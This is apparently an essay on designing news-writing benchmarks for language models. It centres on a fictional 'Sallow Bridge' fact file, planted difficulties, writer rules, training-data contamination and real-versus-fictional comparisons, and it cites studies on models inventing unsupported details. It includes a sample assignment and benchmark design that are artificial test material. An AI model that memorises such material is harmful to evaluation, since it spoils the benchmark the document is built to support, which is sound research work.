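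The word limit determines whether the writer has to select. Suppose a fact takes about 15 words in print and a quotation about 20, including the speaker's name. The whole file would then take about 380 words, so a 400-word report could include all of it. A 250-word report has room for only the 14 important facts and two quotations, so any irrelevant fact would displace more useful material. A file for a 400-word report would need perhaps twice as many facts to force a similar choice.

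### The difficulties to plant, and what they expose

A benchmark by He and colleagues has models write from a list of short claims. To keep the task simple, they excluded contradictions and distracting claims. Even so, when models could omit claims but not add any, at most 70% of any model's outputs were free of unsupported claims. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better. The benchmark also doesn't test how a writer handles untidy material, so the Sallow Bridge file contains five deliberate difficulties.

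The elephant is the most vivid detail in the file, but it has nothing to do with the cracks. A writer who opens with it has chosen colour over news. In a 250-word report, the elephant also takes up space needed for the 2024 warning.

The household counts test what a writer does when two sources conflict. A good report gives both numbers and attributes each to its source. A report that prints only 40, or splits the difference with "about 50", settles the dispute without evidence. Both counts have the same date because *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models follow the more recent source more consistently than the one labelled more reliable. If the association's letter were a day newer, a preference for 65 might reflect only the date.

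Readers will want to know what caused the cracks, but the file doesn't include the cause, so a Sallow Bridge article that blames heavy lorries or a hard winter has made it up. A model that is good at finding facts may still invent missing ones. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 models for both. Llama 3.1 70B, now an old model, found over 90% of the facts that were in the documents but made up answers to nearly half the questions about things that weren't.

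If an article doesn't mention a gap in the fact file, graders can't tell whether the writer noticed it. *Diploma in Journalism Entrance Test 2025 Marking guides* (2025), from the British journalism training body NCTJ, lists the key facts for a story about a campaign against knife crime, then allots up to ten separate marks for questions a reporter should ask next. Benchmark designers can likewise require a short list of questions after the article and mark it separately.

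The condition score of 31 means nothing to a reader who doesn't know the scale. UIL's *News Writing* (2024) reports that 76% of students are "economically disadvantaged" and immediately explains that this means they receive free or reduced-price lunch or other public assistance. The bridge file instead puts the explanation in a separate fact, so the writer has to connect facts 7 and 8 or leave the score out.

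Pellimore's first quotation makes the county look prompt. It may be true, since the 2024 report recommended repairs without calling the bridge unsafe, so the file doesn't support calling it a lie. But quoting it alone still favours the county. A fair article puts the 2024 recommendation next to the quotation and lets readers compare them.

### Rules for the writer

The assignment has to state the rules, because models behave very differently without them. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two small models reference material that covered only some parts of a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to answer only from the material and admit gaps cut the rates to zero and 6%. The pilot had only 30 cases, all written by one person, but the drop is so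 large that a benchmark without such a sentence would mostly measure how models guess at unstated rules.

Even with the instruction, the models sometimes overstated the material. For example, "Many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "no" to a user who asked about using one. A stricter judge model found added claims in 17% and 19% of the parts that the material did cover.

Some rules go further and ban inference altogether. A prompt in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tells models not to "infer, assume, embellish, or generalize". That suits the paper's task of turning a few database entries into a sentence or two, but a journalist has to be able to draw inferences. The bridge assignment allows an inference if the writer can point to facts that it must follow from. Arithmetic passes this test, so an article may say that the county's current estimate is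 five times the 2024 one. The article may also state a plain consequence of the facts, such as that the bridge scored low enough for the county to close it. The graders need the same rule, because Mohammadi found that RAGAS, a standard automatic measure of faithfulness, counts arithmetic on supplied figures as unsupported.

The two estimates also create what Mohammadi calls an inference trap, a tempting conclusion that the material seems to support. The file doesn't explain why the new estimate is five times the old one. The new estimate may cover more work, or prices may have risen, so a writer can't conclude from the file that the two-year delay caused the increase.

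The article may use general background knowledge, for instance that beams hold up a bridge, but no outside knowledge about this town, these people or these events. It therefore cannot include Marrowby's history unless that history is in the file. It also cannot use the phrase "the steel bridge", because the file doesn't specify what the beams are made of.

Audience and date affect what counts as news. In the 2025 UIL packet, the school paper comes out on 27 March and a public meeting about the fake video follows on 31 March, so the contest's tips advise leading with the meeting. A week later that opening would be stale. Participants in the workshop run by Li and colleagues likewise said that text length and audience engagement matter for a summary aimed at readers, while bias and source attribution matter more for one that journalists use during reporting. With all of this settled, the bridge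 assignment reads:

> Write a news report of no more than 250 words for Marrowby's weekly newspaper, to appear on Thursday 5 March 2026. Its readers live in and around the town. Use only the attached file. You may do arithmetic with its figures and draw conclusions that must follow from its facts. You may use general knowledge that any adult would accept, but add nothing about this town, its people or these events. Copy quotations word for word. Where the file leaves a question open, leave it open, and do not write that anyone declined to comment. After the report, list up to three questions you would still want to ask.

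### Why a feature needs scenes in the file

Nobody could write a good feature from those 20 facts, because a feature usually shows people doing things in a particular place and the bridge file has no such moments. A writer told to produce 1,500 vivid words from it can either write a dull article or invent details, such as the baker's face at the window.

Editors may already have published features written that way. In August 2025, Wired and Business Insider removed articles by a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard over concerns that AI had written them. Tobitt reports in *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles* that most of Blanchard's published stories contained case studies of named people whose details Press Gazette couldn't verify.

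Some experimental evidence suggests that asking for vivid writing encourages invention. Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, had models rewrite about 2,000 news articles, once as a summary and once as a story told by an assigned narrator, such as a witness. In the story prompt, they told the models "do not invent facts" but also requested a style vivid enough to illustrate. Judge models found unwarranted additions in 54.6% of the stories and 41.7% of the summaries. The judges differed so much in strictness that the size of the gap is uncertain.

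Park and colleagues also used a program to compare dates and times with the source. In the stories, 66% were not in the source, against 12% in the summaries. The prompt may account for part of this, because it told models to open each story with the year and month, and the average story had fewer than two dates or times. The experiment is also only a rough guide to feature writing, because a feature writer reports what a witness saw instead of speaking as the witness.

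In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed models a social media post with a count of its replies but none of their text, and asked how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in 2% of its prose answers. When it had to fill in a form with a required field for the mood of the replies, it made one up every time, but it never did when the form included an "insufficient evidence" option. The instruction "open with a scene" works a little like a required field if the file has no scene, though a feature is prose and so gives the writer more room to be honest than a form does.

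The solution is to put the scenes in the file. UIL's *Feature Writing* (2019) gives students a separate packet, about a junior firefighter programme, and an hour instead of 45 minutes. The feature version of the bridge file would add pages from a reporter's notebook, split into numbered entries like the other facts and given the status "observed". One entry might record that at 6.40 am on 4 March, Wrenfield put a full tray of rolls back on the rack. Others would give the weather, the sounds and what the reporter could see from the shop door. The article can mention rain only if an entry does. The assignment should also say that a plain opening is acceptable.

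The editors have to rate the facts again for the feature. An elephant that wouldn't cross the bridge is a distraction in a 250-word news report, but the editors might well give it a weight of 1 in a long piece about a town and its bridge.

### Trying the file on two journalists

Before any model sees the file, two journalists who didn't help build it write the article under the same rules. Each notes every point where they wanted to call someone or weren't sure what a fact meant. The builder then fixes the accidental difficulties and leaves the planted ones in.

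Suppose that in the first draft of the bridge file, fact 1 was only that the county had closed the bridge "to all traffic". One journalist wrote that people could still walk across, and the other wrote that they couldn't. The builder would add "including pedestrians". Suppose facts 6a and 6b originally gave the number of households "affected", and one journalist decided that the association must have counted outlying farms. The conflict between the sources would then become a difference in definition, so both facts now give the number of households that lost their only direct road into town.

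Both journalists would surely ask what caused the cracks. The fact file omits this deliberately, but their articles could still reveal a problem with the omission. One of them might write that the county "declined to say", thinking it a fair way to describe a missing answer, and a grader would have to mark it as an invention. This is why the assignment includes a line about declining to comment.

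The pilot also tests the word limit. If both journalists fit in every fact with room to spare, the file needs more material or the limit should be lower. After each repair, the editors rate the changed facts again, and the file gets a new version number. Mohammadi, who revised the grading rules several times, warns that figures from different versions of the rules aren't comparable. The same is true of articles written from different versions of a fact file.

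## Choosing real, recent or fictional facts

Sallow Bridge is fictional because a model's training data may include coverage of a real bridge closure. If the model wrote that inspectors found cracks in two main beams of a real bridge, that fact could have come from the file or from training, so a correct sentence would not show that the model used the file. Inventing a bridge took more work than using a real one, which would have come with inspection reports, quotations and a published article for comparison.

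Stored knowledge can also affect news judgment, where it is harder to spot. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) separates tasks like copying a figure out of a document from tasks where an analyst who knew what happened next would answer differently. It puts deciding what is "important" in the second group. Suppose a real bridge closed and then collapsed a month later. A model trained on coverage of the collapse would be more likely to lead with the old inspection report. A reporter writing on the day of the closure would have to recognize the report's importance without knowing about the collapse.

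Telling a model to use only the file reduces added facts, as Mohammadi's pilot found, but it may not stop the model from using its training data to make choices. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o, now an old model, to ignore everything after 2010 and forecast whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for later quarters within its training data. For quarters after its training data ended, it was right 40% of the time.

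### How news tests go stale

*NeoQA* reports an experiment in which GPT-4 Turbo answered 2,208 multiple-choice questions from weekly news quizzes, dated June 2022 to September 2024, without any articles to consult. Most of the questions came from RealTimeQA, a test for systems that look up current news. GPT-4 Turbo answered the older questions more accurately, which suggests that it had learned much of the news in training. Its accuracy fell sharply around March 2023, although its reported training cutoff was December 2023. Even on later news it beat the 25% expected from guessing, probably because common sense rules out some wrong answers.

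*NeoQA* acknowledges that the quizzes may also have become harder. The model is long out of date, and current models have probably trained on news from that whole period. The gap between March and December still matters because it suggests that a model's knowledge can become sparse well before its stated cutoff. Two models with the same cutoff may therefore have learned different amounts about the same event. If both write from a file on that event, stored knowledge could change their ranking as well as their scores.

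### What each source of facts controls and costs

A builder can get facts from five kinds of source:

| Source of facts | What a model may already know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Published events | The facts, the angle newspapers chose and what happened next | Little work, but copyright can prevent release |
| Events after the training cutoff | Background and early signs of the event | New files for each generation of models |
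| Unpublished newsroom files | Anything already public about the people and places | Permission, confidentiality and little outside checking |
| Real files with names and figures changed | The original event, if the model recognises it | Hours of careful editing, and some lost context |
| Fictional files | Common sense and how such stories usually go | Writing the file and checking that it is realistic and consistent |

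Published events are the easiest source to use, but a builder may be unable to share them. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) notes that copyright prevented the public release of TripleFact, an earlier dataset for detecting fake news. LiveFact's own dataset keeps only the titles, outlets and publication times of its source articles, which is much less than a fact file needs.

LiveFact also tests fake-news detection, and Xu and colleagues plan to renew it every month with events too recent for models to have seen in training. For the first edition, they collected 737 events in November 2025 from the World section of Google News, along with 25,064 search results about them. OpenAI's o4-mini then wrote 4,392 claims for about $56, split about evenly among true, false and unverifiable. The team reviewed everything in at least three rounds and says this human review limits how many claims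 it can release each month. A fact file would need even more human work, because three editors have to rate its facts and two journalists have to try it out.

A set of recent facts goes out of date when developers train new models on the months it covers. GPT-5.2, one of the models in the first edition, had a training cutoff of August 2025, so the November events were new to it, but a model trained in 2026 may well have seen them. Replacing the set also makes progress hard to track because, as *NeoQA* points out, scores can change when the questions do. A builder could rerun the older models on each new set, but only while developers still offer them.

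Even an event after the cutoff may not be entirely new to a model. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) drew 200 of its questions from news articles dated 17 or 18 November 2025. The paper says that earlier data may have foreshadowed some of the events. This problem is especially likely with a bridge closure. If a real county had put its 2024 inspection report online, a model could have learned about the weak beams two years before the closure.

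Unpublished newsroom files would be the most realistic source, and models would know little about their contents. But no organisation in the Northwestern workshop agreed to release internal data for a public benchmark. Caution is reasonable, because a reporter's notes may name a source whom the article kept anonymous, or contain an accusation that the newspaper's lawyer removed from the article. Testing a commercial model on those notes also usually means sending them to another company. A newsroom can run such a test privately, but outsiders could not check its scores.

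### Changing the names in a real file

A builder can also take a real file and disguise it. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles, using rules to keep each document coherent. For instance, the new numbers of dead and injured have to add up to the new casualty total. Events have to stay in order, and new values have to stay close enough to the old ones to avoid implausible results, such as a person living to 800. When a place gets a new name, the word for its inhabitants has to change too.

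A language model drafted the rules and the questions about each document, and 15 people corrected them. The work took about 200 hours, or two per document. Models did up to 15.7% worse on the altered versions, so results on fictional facts may not hold for real ones. Researchers have also studied this question with a dataset called SynthWorlds.

The Sallow Bridge file would need similar rules if it came from a real event. The baker compares sales on 4 March 2026 with "a normal Wednesday", so any new date would have to be a Wednesday. The bridge's condition score would have to stay below the county's threshold for closing a bridge.

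A model may recognise an event even when every name has been changed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the names, numbers, places and dates in the transcript of a company's call with investors and gave it to GPT-4o. The model correctly identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. It also recognised the company in every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

Newer models can do this too. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) masked news about large American companies and asked models to pick the right company from four of similar size in the same sector. Commercial models released in October 2026 were right 62% to 74% of the time, compared with 28% for a guess based only on how much news each company attracts.

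Masking worked much better in a stock-trading test in *From Knowing to Doing* (2026). The test replaced ticker symbols and dates with aliases, and ten attackers recovered both in at most 1.5% of cases. Recovering an exact stock and date is much harder than choosing among four companies, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Trading data probably also contain fewer telling details than news does, and a fact file is closer to news. Any model that had read about a real circus elephant refusing to cross a bridge in 1931 could identify the town from that detail. But these studies used large companies with plenty of coverage, and a minor local event may be easier to disguise.

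The disguise can also remove information that a writer needs. In *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini predicted cuts to companies' credit ratings better from the original transcripts of their calls with investors than from anonymised ones. The calls took place after the model's training cutoff, so memorised outcomes are unlikely to explain the difference. The paper gives the example of a firm laying off 10,000 employees, which suggests deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but may look like good cost control at a profitable technology company.

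That study replaced names with placeholders such as "FIRM_1" or paraphrased the text. Believable new names might lose less context, but a made-up company still has no reputation for the reader to draw on. A builder who disguises a real file may have to add some of that context as facts, such as how large a repair bill is compared with the county's annual budget.

### How NeoQA builds a fictional world

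A fictional file has no original event for a model to recognise, unless its plot is a real story with new names. The procedure in *NeoQA* is designed to avoid such plots. Its dataset has 15 separate timelines of ten events each, and GPT-4o wrote the events, articles and questions.

Each timeline starts with a one-sentence premise that contains no names, such as a city planning its first seafood festival. GPT-4o turns the premise into ten sentences, then adds up to two details to each, which gives 20 to 30 single-sentence facts for the event. In a separate step, GPT-4o checks these facts against all earlier events in the timeline and corrects contradictions.

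Next, the system looks up every new name in Wikipedia. If it finds a match, GPT-4o proposes other names until one has no match. Each person, place and organisation also gets a profile, which GPT-4o updates after every event so that a character keeps the same job and history.

Fictional names would do little good if the plot followed a real scandal step by step. GPT-4o therefore generates several directions for the next event, and the system picks one at random. GPT-4o then writes three mutually exclusive versions of that event, and the system again picks one at random. For Sallow Bridge, the three versions might be that the county approves the repairs, decides to demolish the bridge or sells it to a private owner. The chosen version becomes part of the timeline, and later events have to follow from it. These random choices make the plot less likely to follow the course of events most familiar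 from the model's training data.

Finally, GPT-4o writes news articles in four editorial styles: objective, sensational, progressive and conservative. For each article, it chooses some of the event's facts, writes a draft, removes claims that the facts don't support, and adds any chosen fact that is missing. This produces 1,800 articles, twelve per event. Because every article has a list of the facts it should contain, the researchers can remove a fact from the evidence and know which questions have become unanswerable. A benchmark for news writing could do the same with a fact file, for example by giving some writers a version of the Sallow Bridge file without the 2024 inspection report.

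### How good the generated material is

The researchers generated 2,639 questions meant to be answerable from the facts. They discarded 1,122 of them, mostly because GPT-4o couldn't answer its own questions from the facts it had chosen. Anyone who generates a fact file with a model can expect to discard a lot of material.

A smaller language model also checked whether each article's text supported each fact. It found that a chosen fact was in the article in 98.1% of cases, and that a fact left out was absent in 92.2%. In most of the remaining 7.8%, it gave no usable answer. It found a fact that was supposed to be missing in only 0.5% of cases.

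Three human annotators checked each of 350 sampled questions. The majority agreed with the dataset's answer 94% of the time, but the annotators agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa of 0.516 (a measure that corrects for chance agreement). The hardest questions for them asked for a detail too specific for the evidence to settle, and on those the majority matched the dataset 87% of the time. The annotators also had an easier task than the models, because they chose from two or three options instead of seven and each option came with a machine-written justification.

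### What models do when a fact is missing

The main experiment asked models to answer when the articles contained enough evidence and to choose "unanswerable" when they didn't. The score combines accuracy on the two kinds of question the way F1 combines precision and recall, so a model that always gives an answer scores zero. Qwen2.5 32B did best of the seven models in the main experiment, scoring 53.2 out of 100. On questions that required combining facts from two places, it was right 79.4% of the time when the evidence was complete, but chose "unanswerable" only 41.7% of the time when a necessary fact was missing. GPT-4 Turbo, tested on a smaller sample, had a wider gap, at 88% and 25.3%.

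One question asks what the writer of an investigative piece about a restaurant's suppliers said about a new certification scheme. One article identifies the writer as Selvia Renek, and another reports Renek's view of the scheme. When the researchers removed the articles that linked Renek to the piece, the second article still reported the view, but nothing showed that Renek had written the piece. In cases like this, between 69.7% and 90.7% of the models' errors were the answer that would have been correct with full evidence, which the models gave by assuming the missing connection without support.

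These models are old, and current ones may do much better, but the same mistake could easily appear in a news article. Suppose a version of the Sallow Bridge file includes Anneke Dorsall's quotation but not the fact that she chairs the residents' association. If an article still calls her the chair, that detail is a guess, perhaps made because the association wrote to the county. If Dorsall were real, a grader couldn't rule out that the detail came from the model's training data.

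Models can also use what they already know to guess some answers about a fictional dataset. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo a sample of four-option questions without the articles. It got 24.4% right on questions about the time between two events, which is about chance, but 53.6% on questions that combined two facts. The researchers found no obvious clues in the wording, and suspect that text generated by GPT-4o follows patterns that a language model can partly predict. If so, a fact file written by one company's model might give related models an advantage, which is a good reason for people to write the file or at least rewrite it thoroughly.

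### Making fiction realistic and varied

Kirchenbauer and colleagues checked for guessing when they built *FictionalQA*. They had GPT-4o answer each question twice, once with the fictional document and once without. Their multiple-choice tests used only questions GPT-4o couldn't answer without the document.

A builder can run a similar check on a fact file by giving a model only the assignment and asking it to predict the facts. Many models would probably guess that inspectors had found cracks in a closed bridge, but none is likely to guess that the 2024 report put repairs at £180,000. Hard-to-guess facts like the repair figure are better evidence that a writer has used the file.

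It's also hard to generate many stories that are both different and believable. To vary the premises, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o include certain unusual words and a specified year in each one. They also steered it away from science fiction. They note that an earlier fictional dataset relies heavily on futuristic scenarios such as interstellar travel, while a more realistic one, curated by hand, has only 75 news articles. GPT-4o then wrote news stories, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts from each premise. A fact file needs a similar mix, because a reporter's material might include an official notice, an angry letter and a shop sign, all written differently.

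*NeoQA* does not measure how natural its articles sound, partly because there is no real coverage to compare them with. One character, Selvia Renek, is a citizen of "Varentia" who posts on "SnapGram". A model could infer from such names that the story is made up, and might then treat the material differently from a reporter's notes. The Sallow Bridge file uses an ordinary county and pounds sterling to make this less likely.

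Another risk is that an ordinary name might belong to a real person. Most bakers and county engineers have no Wikipedia entry, so a search there would miss them. Tighidet and colleagues also searched the web for each new name, and a benchmark builder should do the same before publishing a story in which an engineer fails to act on a warning.

Accidental contradictions in the file are another problem because they can look like deliberate tests. *NeoQA* warns that its timelines may contain undetected inconsistencies. If the Sallow Bridge file accidentally gave two different lengths for the detour, a careful writer would report both, and a grader might mark the article wrong. Human writers make such mistakes too, but with only 20 facts, an editor can check each one against all the others.

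### When fictional facts leak

Once a fictional file is public, a developer may collect it along with other web pages and train a model on it. To test how models learn such material, Kirchenbauer and colleagues continued training several small models on ordinary web text mixed with fictional documents, which made up 5% of the samples. The models could almost never complete a fictional document word for word before this training, but they could reproduce passages exactly after seeing the documents repeatedly. A real training run would probably repeat a benchmark far less often, so the experiment doesn't predict how quickly a model would memorize Sallow Bridge.

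The models learned least from structured lists of facts and more from varied documents that retold them. A news benchmark's articles may therefore be a greater leak risk than its fact file. If a builder publishes fifty articles about Sallow Bridge to support the scores, each one retells its facts. But outsiders can't check the grading without seeing articles. One compromise is to publish them only after replacing the fact file with a new one.

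Encryption helps prevent models from being trained on a dataset by accident. The *NeoQA* dataset is encrypted, and its public description includes the five-digit key. A program that collects web pages will pick up only scrambled text, but a researcher can open the dataset in minutes, and so can anyone who wants to train a model on it deliberately. The licence also forbids sharing altered versions, though people can ignore it.

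A private file gives stronger protection, but a builder who tests commercial models has to send it to their makers and so needs their agreement not to train on it. Another option is to keep making new files. Kirchenbauer and colleagues released their generation code as well as their data so that others can produce a fresh set. But new fictional files make progress as hard to track as new real ones do.

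Replacing names with fictional ones can help detect whether a model has already seen a test's answers. Xu and colleagues simulated such a leak by training a version of Qwen3-30B on LiveFact's questions and answers, which raised its accuracy from 77.00% to 99.89%. When they replaced the names in the questions and evidence, its accuracy fell to 84.77%. Their contamination score multiplies the drop in performance by the share of answers that change, so it is high only when both are large. The original model scored 0.08 and the leaked model 5.18. The leaked model still did better on the altered questions than the original had on the unaltered ones, so changing the names helped detect the leak but may not have removed all of its benefit.

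A builder could keep a private second version of the Sallow Bridge file with a different town, different people and a detour of 17 kilometres. If a new model writes from that version but gives the detour as 14, the published figure, it has probably seen the published file. A model that writes 17 may still have seen it because, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out, a test that finds no memorised knowledge may have failed to trigger it.

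## Testing whether results on fictional facts hold for real ones

Newsrooms that draft articles with a model give it notes about real councils, companies and people, so a benchmark made of fictional fact files is useful to them only if models handle real and fictional facts in much the same way. Nobody seems to have tested this for articles. Researchers have tested it for related tasks, with mixed results.

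### What a fictional file can stand in for

Much of the work in the Sallow Bridge assignment doesn't depend on who the people are. A writer has to connect the recommended repairs, the county's failure to make them and the closure two years later to see that the 2024 inspection report is the main news. A story about a real bridge would require the same reasoning, and the writer would still need to give both household counts and name the source of each. Because the file is fictional, the writer can't be remembering details from elsewhere, so any detail the file doesn't support is made up.

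*SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes factual knowledge about a particular name, such as the years in which Barack Obama was president, from domain-general knowledge that isn't tied to a name, such as the fact that hospitals have doctors. A fictional file removes only the first kind, so most objections to fictional files concern what a writer does, or ought to do, with facts about particular names.

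When an article uses real names, a model may add facts from its training data. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares a model's internal activity for real and invented names. Nikola Tesla's name brought up words such as "alternating" and "electric", and Marie Curie's brought up "radioactive". Invented names brought up little more than fragments of the names themselves. But Tesla and Curie are some of the most famous names in science, and a word that surfaces inside a model may not appear in the article it writes. A model would probably be much less likely to add facts about a county engineer never quoted in a newspaper.

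Real subjects also have a history that affects what counts as news. If a real county had already closed three bridges that year, a local reporter might make the pattern the story. The reporter might also notice that a 140-kilometre detour is impossible in a county 40 kilometres wide. A fictional file can test these skills only if it includes the earlier closures and the county's width, but including them makes the pattern and the error easier to spot. No experiment seems to have measured how much this matters for articles. The nearest evidence is Wu, Yang and colleagues' finding that a model predicted credit rating cuts less well from anonymised transcripts.

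False claims about real people can also do harm, while one about Ruth Pellimore hurts nobody because she doesn't exist. In an example from *LEMON* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, summarised a real article that gave the start and end times of an airline ramp agent's shift. The summary added that the agent had been working overtime and "was reportedly exhausted", and that Alaska Airlines was investigating the error. A grader would count the same three inventions if the airline were fictional, but a real airline could sue over them. A model might also write more or less carefully about real people, though no study seems to have tested this.

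### SynthWorlds and the knowledge advantage gap

Gu and colleagues built two sets of 6,290 documents with the same sentence structure but different names and dates. They started with facts from Wikidata, a public database, and used a language model to rename every person, place and organisation, keeping related names related. For example, Ryan Reynolds, born in Vancouver, becomes Derek Veylan, born in Metronis, and George Vancouver, whom the city is named after, becomes Altheon Metronis. They also moved every date forward by 39 years.

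A model then wrote each document from the renamed facts, and a later step put the real names back. This order was used because a model writing about Austria might add facts about Vienna from its training data, which it can't do for a country with an invented name. Finally, Gu and colleagues told a model that each renamed page disguised a real subject, asked it to guess which one, and removed every page it guessed correctly. This check cost $188, about half the $372 spent on the whole dataset.

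The knowledge advantage gap is the difference between a model's scores on the two sets:

KA = P_R − P_S

P_R is the score with real names and P_S is the score with synthetic ones. A positive gap means the model did better with names it knew.

One task uses questions that require facts from several pages, such as who gave their name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born. The score is an F1 from 0 to 100, based on how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. Models answered with no documents, after one search, after alternating between searching and reasoning, or when given ten documents that included every one required for the answer.

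| Model | KA, no documents | KA, one search | KA, repeated search | Documents supplied, real names | Documents supplied, synthetic names | KA, documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.4 | 25.4 | 16.2 | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.8 | 20.1 | 8.5 | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.8 | 21.5 | 14.7 | 73.6 | 82.8 | −9.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15.5 | 20.8 | 12.3 | 66.4 | 76.7 | −10.3 |

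Without documents, the models scored about 20 on real names and close to zero on synthetic ones, so the renaming kept them from answering from memory. When the models searched for documents, there was still a large gap between real and synthetic names, partly because the search tool, which relies on a language model, found fewer of the right documents when the names were synthetic.

When models are given all the documents, the condition most like a fact file, the gap turns negative, meaning they score lower with real names than with fictional ones. Gu and colleagues attribute this to remembered facts, which distract models from the text when the names are real. If the same happened with articles, a benchmark of fictional files would overstate how well models do on real ones. The overstatement would also vary by model, since real names lower scores by anywhere from 2.0 to 10.3 points.

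The order of the models changes slightly too. Gemini 2.0 Flash is second on real names and third on synthetic ones, behind gpt-oss-120b. Their uncertainty ranges overlap in both conditions, so the swap may be chance.

In the other task, a model has to get from one page to another by following links, in at most 30 steps. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, it succeeded 50.8% of the time with real names and 19.8% with synthetic ones. Letting it read the pages as well raised these figures to 52.3% and 30.6%. Even when they could read the pages, all six models tested on this task did better with real names, by 9.1 to 21.7 percentage points.

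Gu and colleagues also looked at the reasoning that two models wrote down. With real names and the full text of each page available, 35% of GPT-5-mini's steps and 15% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's included information that had not appeared on any page so far. With synthetic names, this never happened. This is fairly direct evidence that real names lead models to bring in outside facts even when they have text to work from. But these were private working notes for a navigation puzzle, where outside facts help, and a writer told to use only the file might leave such facts out.

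Neither task involves writing an article. The answer to each question is a single name or date, so it can't include a lede or an extra fact about the bridge.

### Other comparisons of real and invented material

Results on MemoReason, the set of disguised Wikipedia introductions, were the opposite. Tighidet and colleagues also gave models the whole document, but all nine models did worse on the fictional versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points overall. The two tests differ in their questions, their documents and how they treat numbers, so it is hard to say why the results conflict. A builder can't assume that fictional files are easier or harder than real ones.

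The models ranked in the same order on the real and fictional documents, except that those in seventh and eighth place swapped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led gpt-oss-120b by 2.0 points on both. That is encouraging, because models with close scores are the most likely to swap places.

Some of the questions could not be answered from the document. The models seemed slightly more likely to answer these anyway when the names were real, as one would expect if they were relying on memory, but the difference was not statistically significant.

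*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), a benchmark that measures whether models ignore unreliable sources, comes closer to news. In one part, a model reads two documents that disagree about a number, one written in the style of a trustworthy source, such as an encyclopedia, and the other in the style of an unreliable one, such as fan fiction. The documents describe invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. To see whether the invented material had skewed the results, Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated this part with 413 pairs of real news articles, each pairing a Reuters article with one on the same topic from an unreliable site. They added a made-up detail, such as the colour of someone's shirt, to both articles and made the two versions disagree.

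Error rates were higher on the real articles than on the synthetic ones: 43.1% against 32.3% for Llama 3.3 70B, 28.8% against 20.3% for GPT-4o, and 24.0% against 9.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three models, all now old, ranked in the same order on both sets. Gemini had a clear lead of 11.0 points over GPT-4o on the synthetic articles, but its lead on the real ones was only 4.8 points, which could be chance in a sample of that size.

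Real names probably don't explain all of the rise. Two news articles look more alike than an encyclopedia entry and a piece of fan fiction, so the unreliable one is harder to spot. Also, most of Gemini's errors were refusals to choose between the two documents, which the test counts as wrong. In an article about Sallow Bridge, declining to choose between 40 and 65 households would be correct. In the part of the benchmark closest to journalism, models write a factual summary from several sources, but Ahdritz and Kleiman ran that part only on synthetic documents.

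### Whether models notice that a file is fictional

A model that is checking for invented things can recognize them even when their names are plausible. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, whether various things were real or fictional and measured the probability it gave to "real". The average was 0.946 for 24 real names and 0.008 for 24 invented ones. The invented names included Draymoor Bridge and the town of Harrowdeen, which sound as plausible as Marrowby. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reports something similar. Its final list has 146 real, fictional and made-up names, and the researchers dropped only five others because the model couldn't classify them.

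But a direct question introduces the idea of fiction, which a writing assignment doesn't. The real names on Sutradhar and Roger's list also include landmarks such as the Øresund Bridge. A small road bridge that has never made the news might seem as fictional to the model as Draymoor does. Ahdritz and Kleiman report that their models sometimes treated the information as possibly fictional, but note that the models might have reacted the same way to real events from after their training. If so, a model could also mistake a file of recent local news for fiction.

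There is little evidence on whether the suspicion changes the article, which is what matters for a benchmark. Sutradhar and Roger put false facts in the prompt, and when the ordinary model went along with one, it almost always cited the prompt as its source. Words such as "false" and "wrong" also appeared in its internal activity far more often than they did for true facts. But many of those false facts, unlike anything in the Sallow Bridge file, contradicted what the model had learned in training, for instance by saying that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995.

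The closest match to fictional facts is a group of facts dated after the model's training, which it had no earlier knowledge of. Even models that Sutradhar and Roger had trained to adopt facts from the prompt as their own tended to attribute these later facts to the prompt. In a news article, the same tendency might produce more phrases like "according to the county notice". A model could then score higher on attribution for fictional files than for files about subjects it knows. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

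### An experiment with articles

One test is to have several models write articles from real fact files and from copies of those files with the names changed. A builder might start with 30 real files drawn from public documents such as inspection reports and council minutes. Ten would cover subjects that newspapers wrote about heavily before the models' training cutoffs, ten would cover obscure subjects from the same period, and ten would cover events after the cutoffs. If real names make articles worse because the models remember the subjects, the difference between the real and renamed versions should be large for the famous subjects and close to zero for the recent events. A difference on the recent files would suggest another cause, such as invented names that look fake.

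The fictional twins need all their names and numbers replaced. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of those in a document, accuracy fell as the replaced share rose towards half, then partly recovered when they replaced everything. A half-renamed file contains false statements about things the model recognises, so it is a poor substitute for either the real file or the fully renamed one. The new names also should not come from known fiction, as the renaming instructions in *NeoQA* require.

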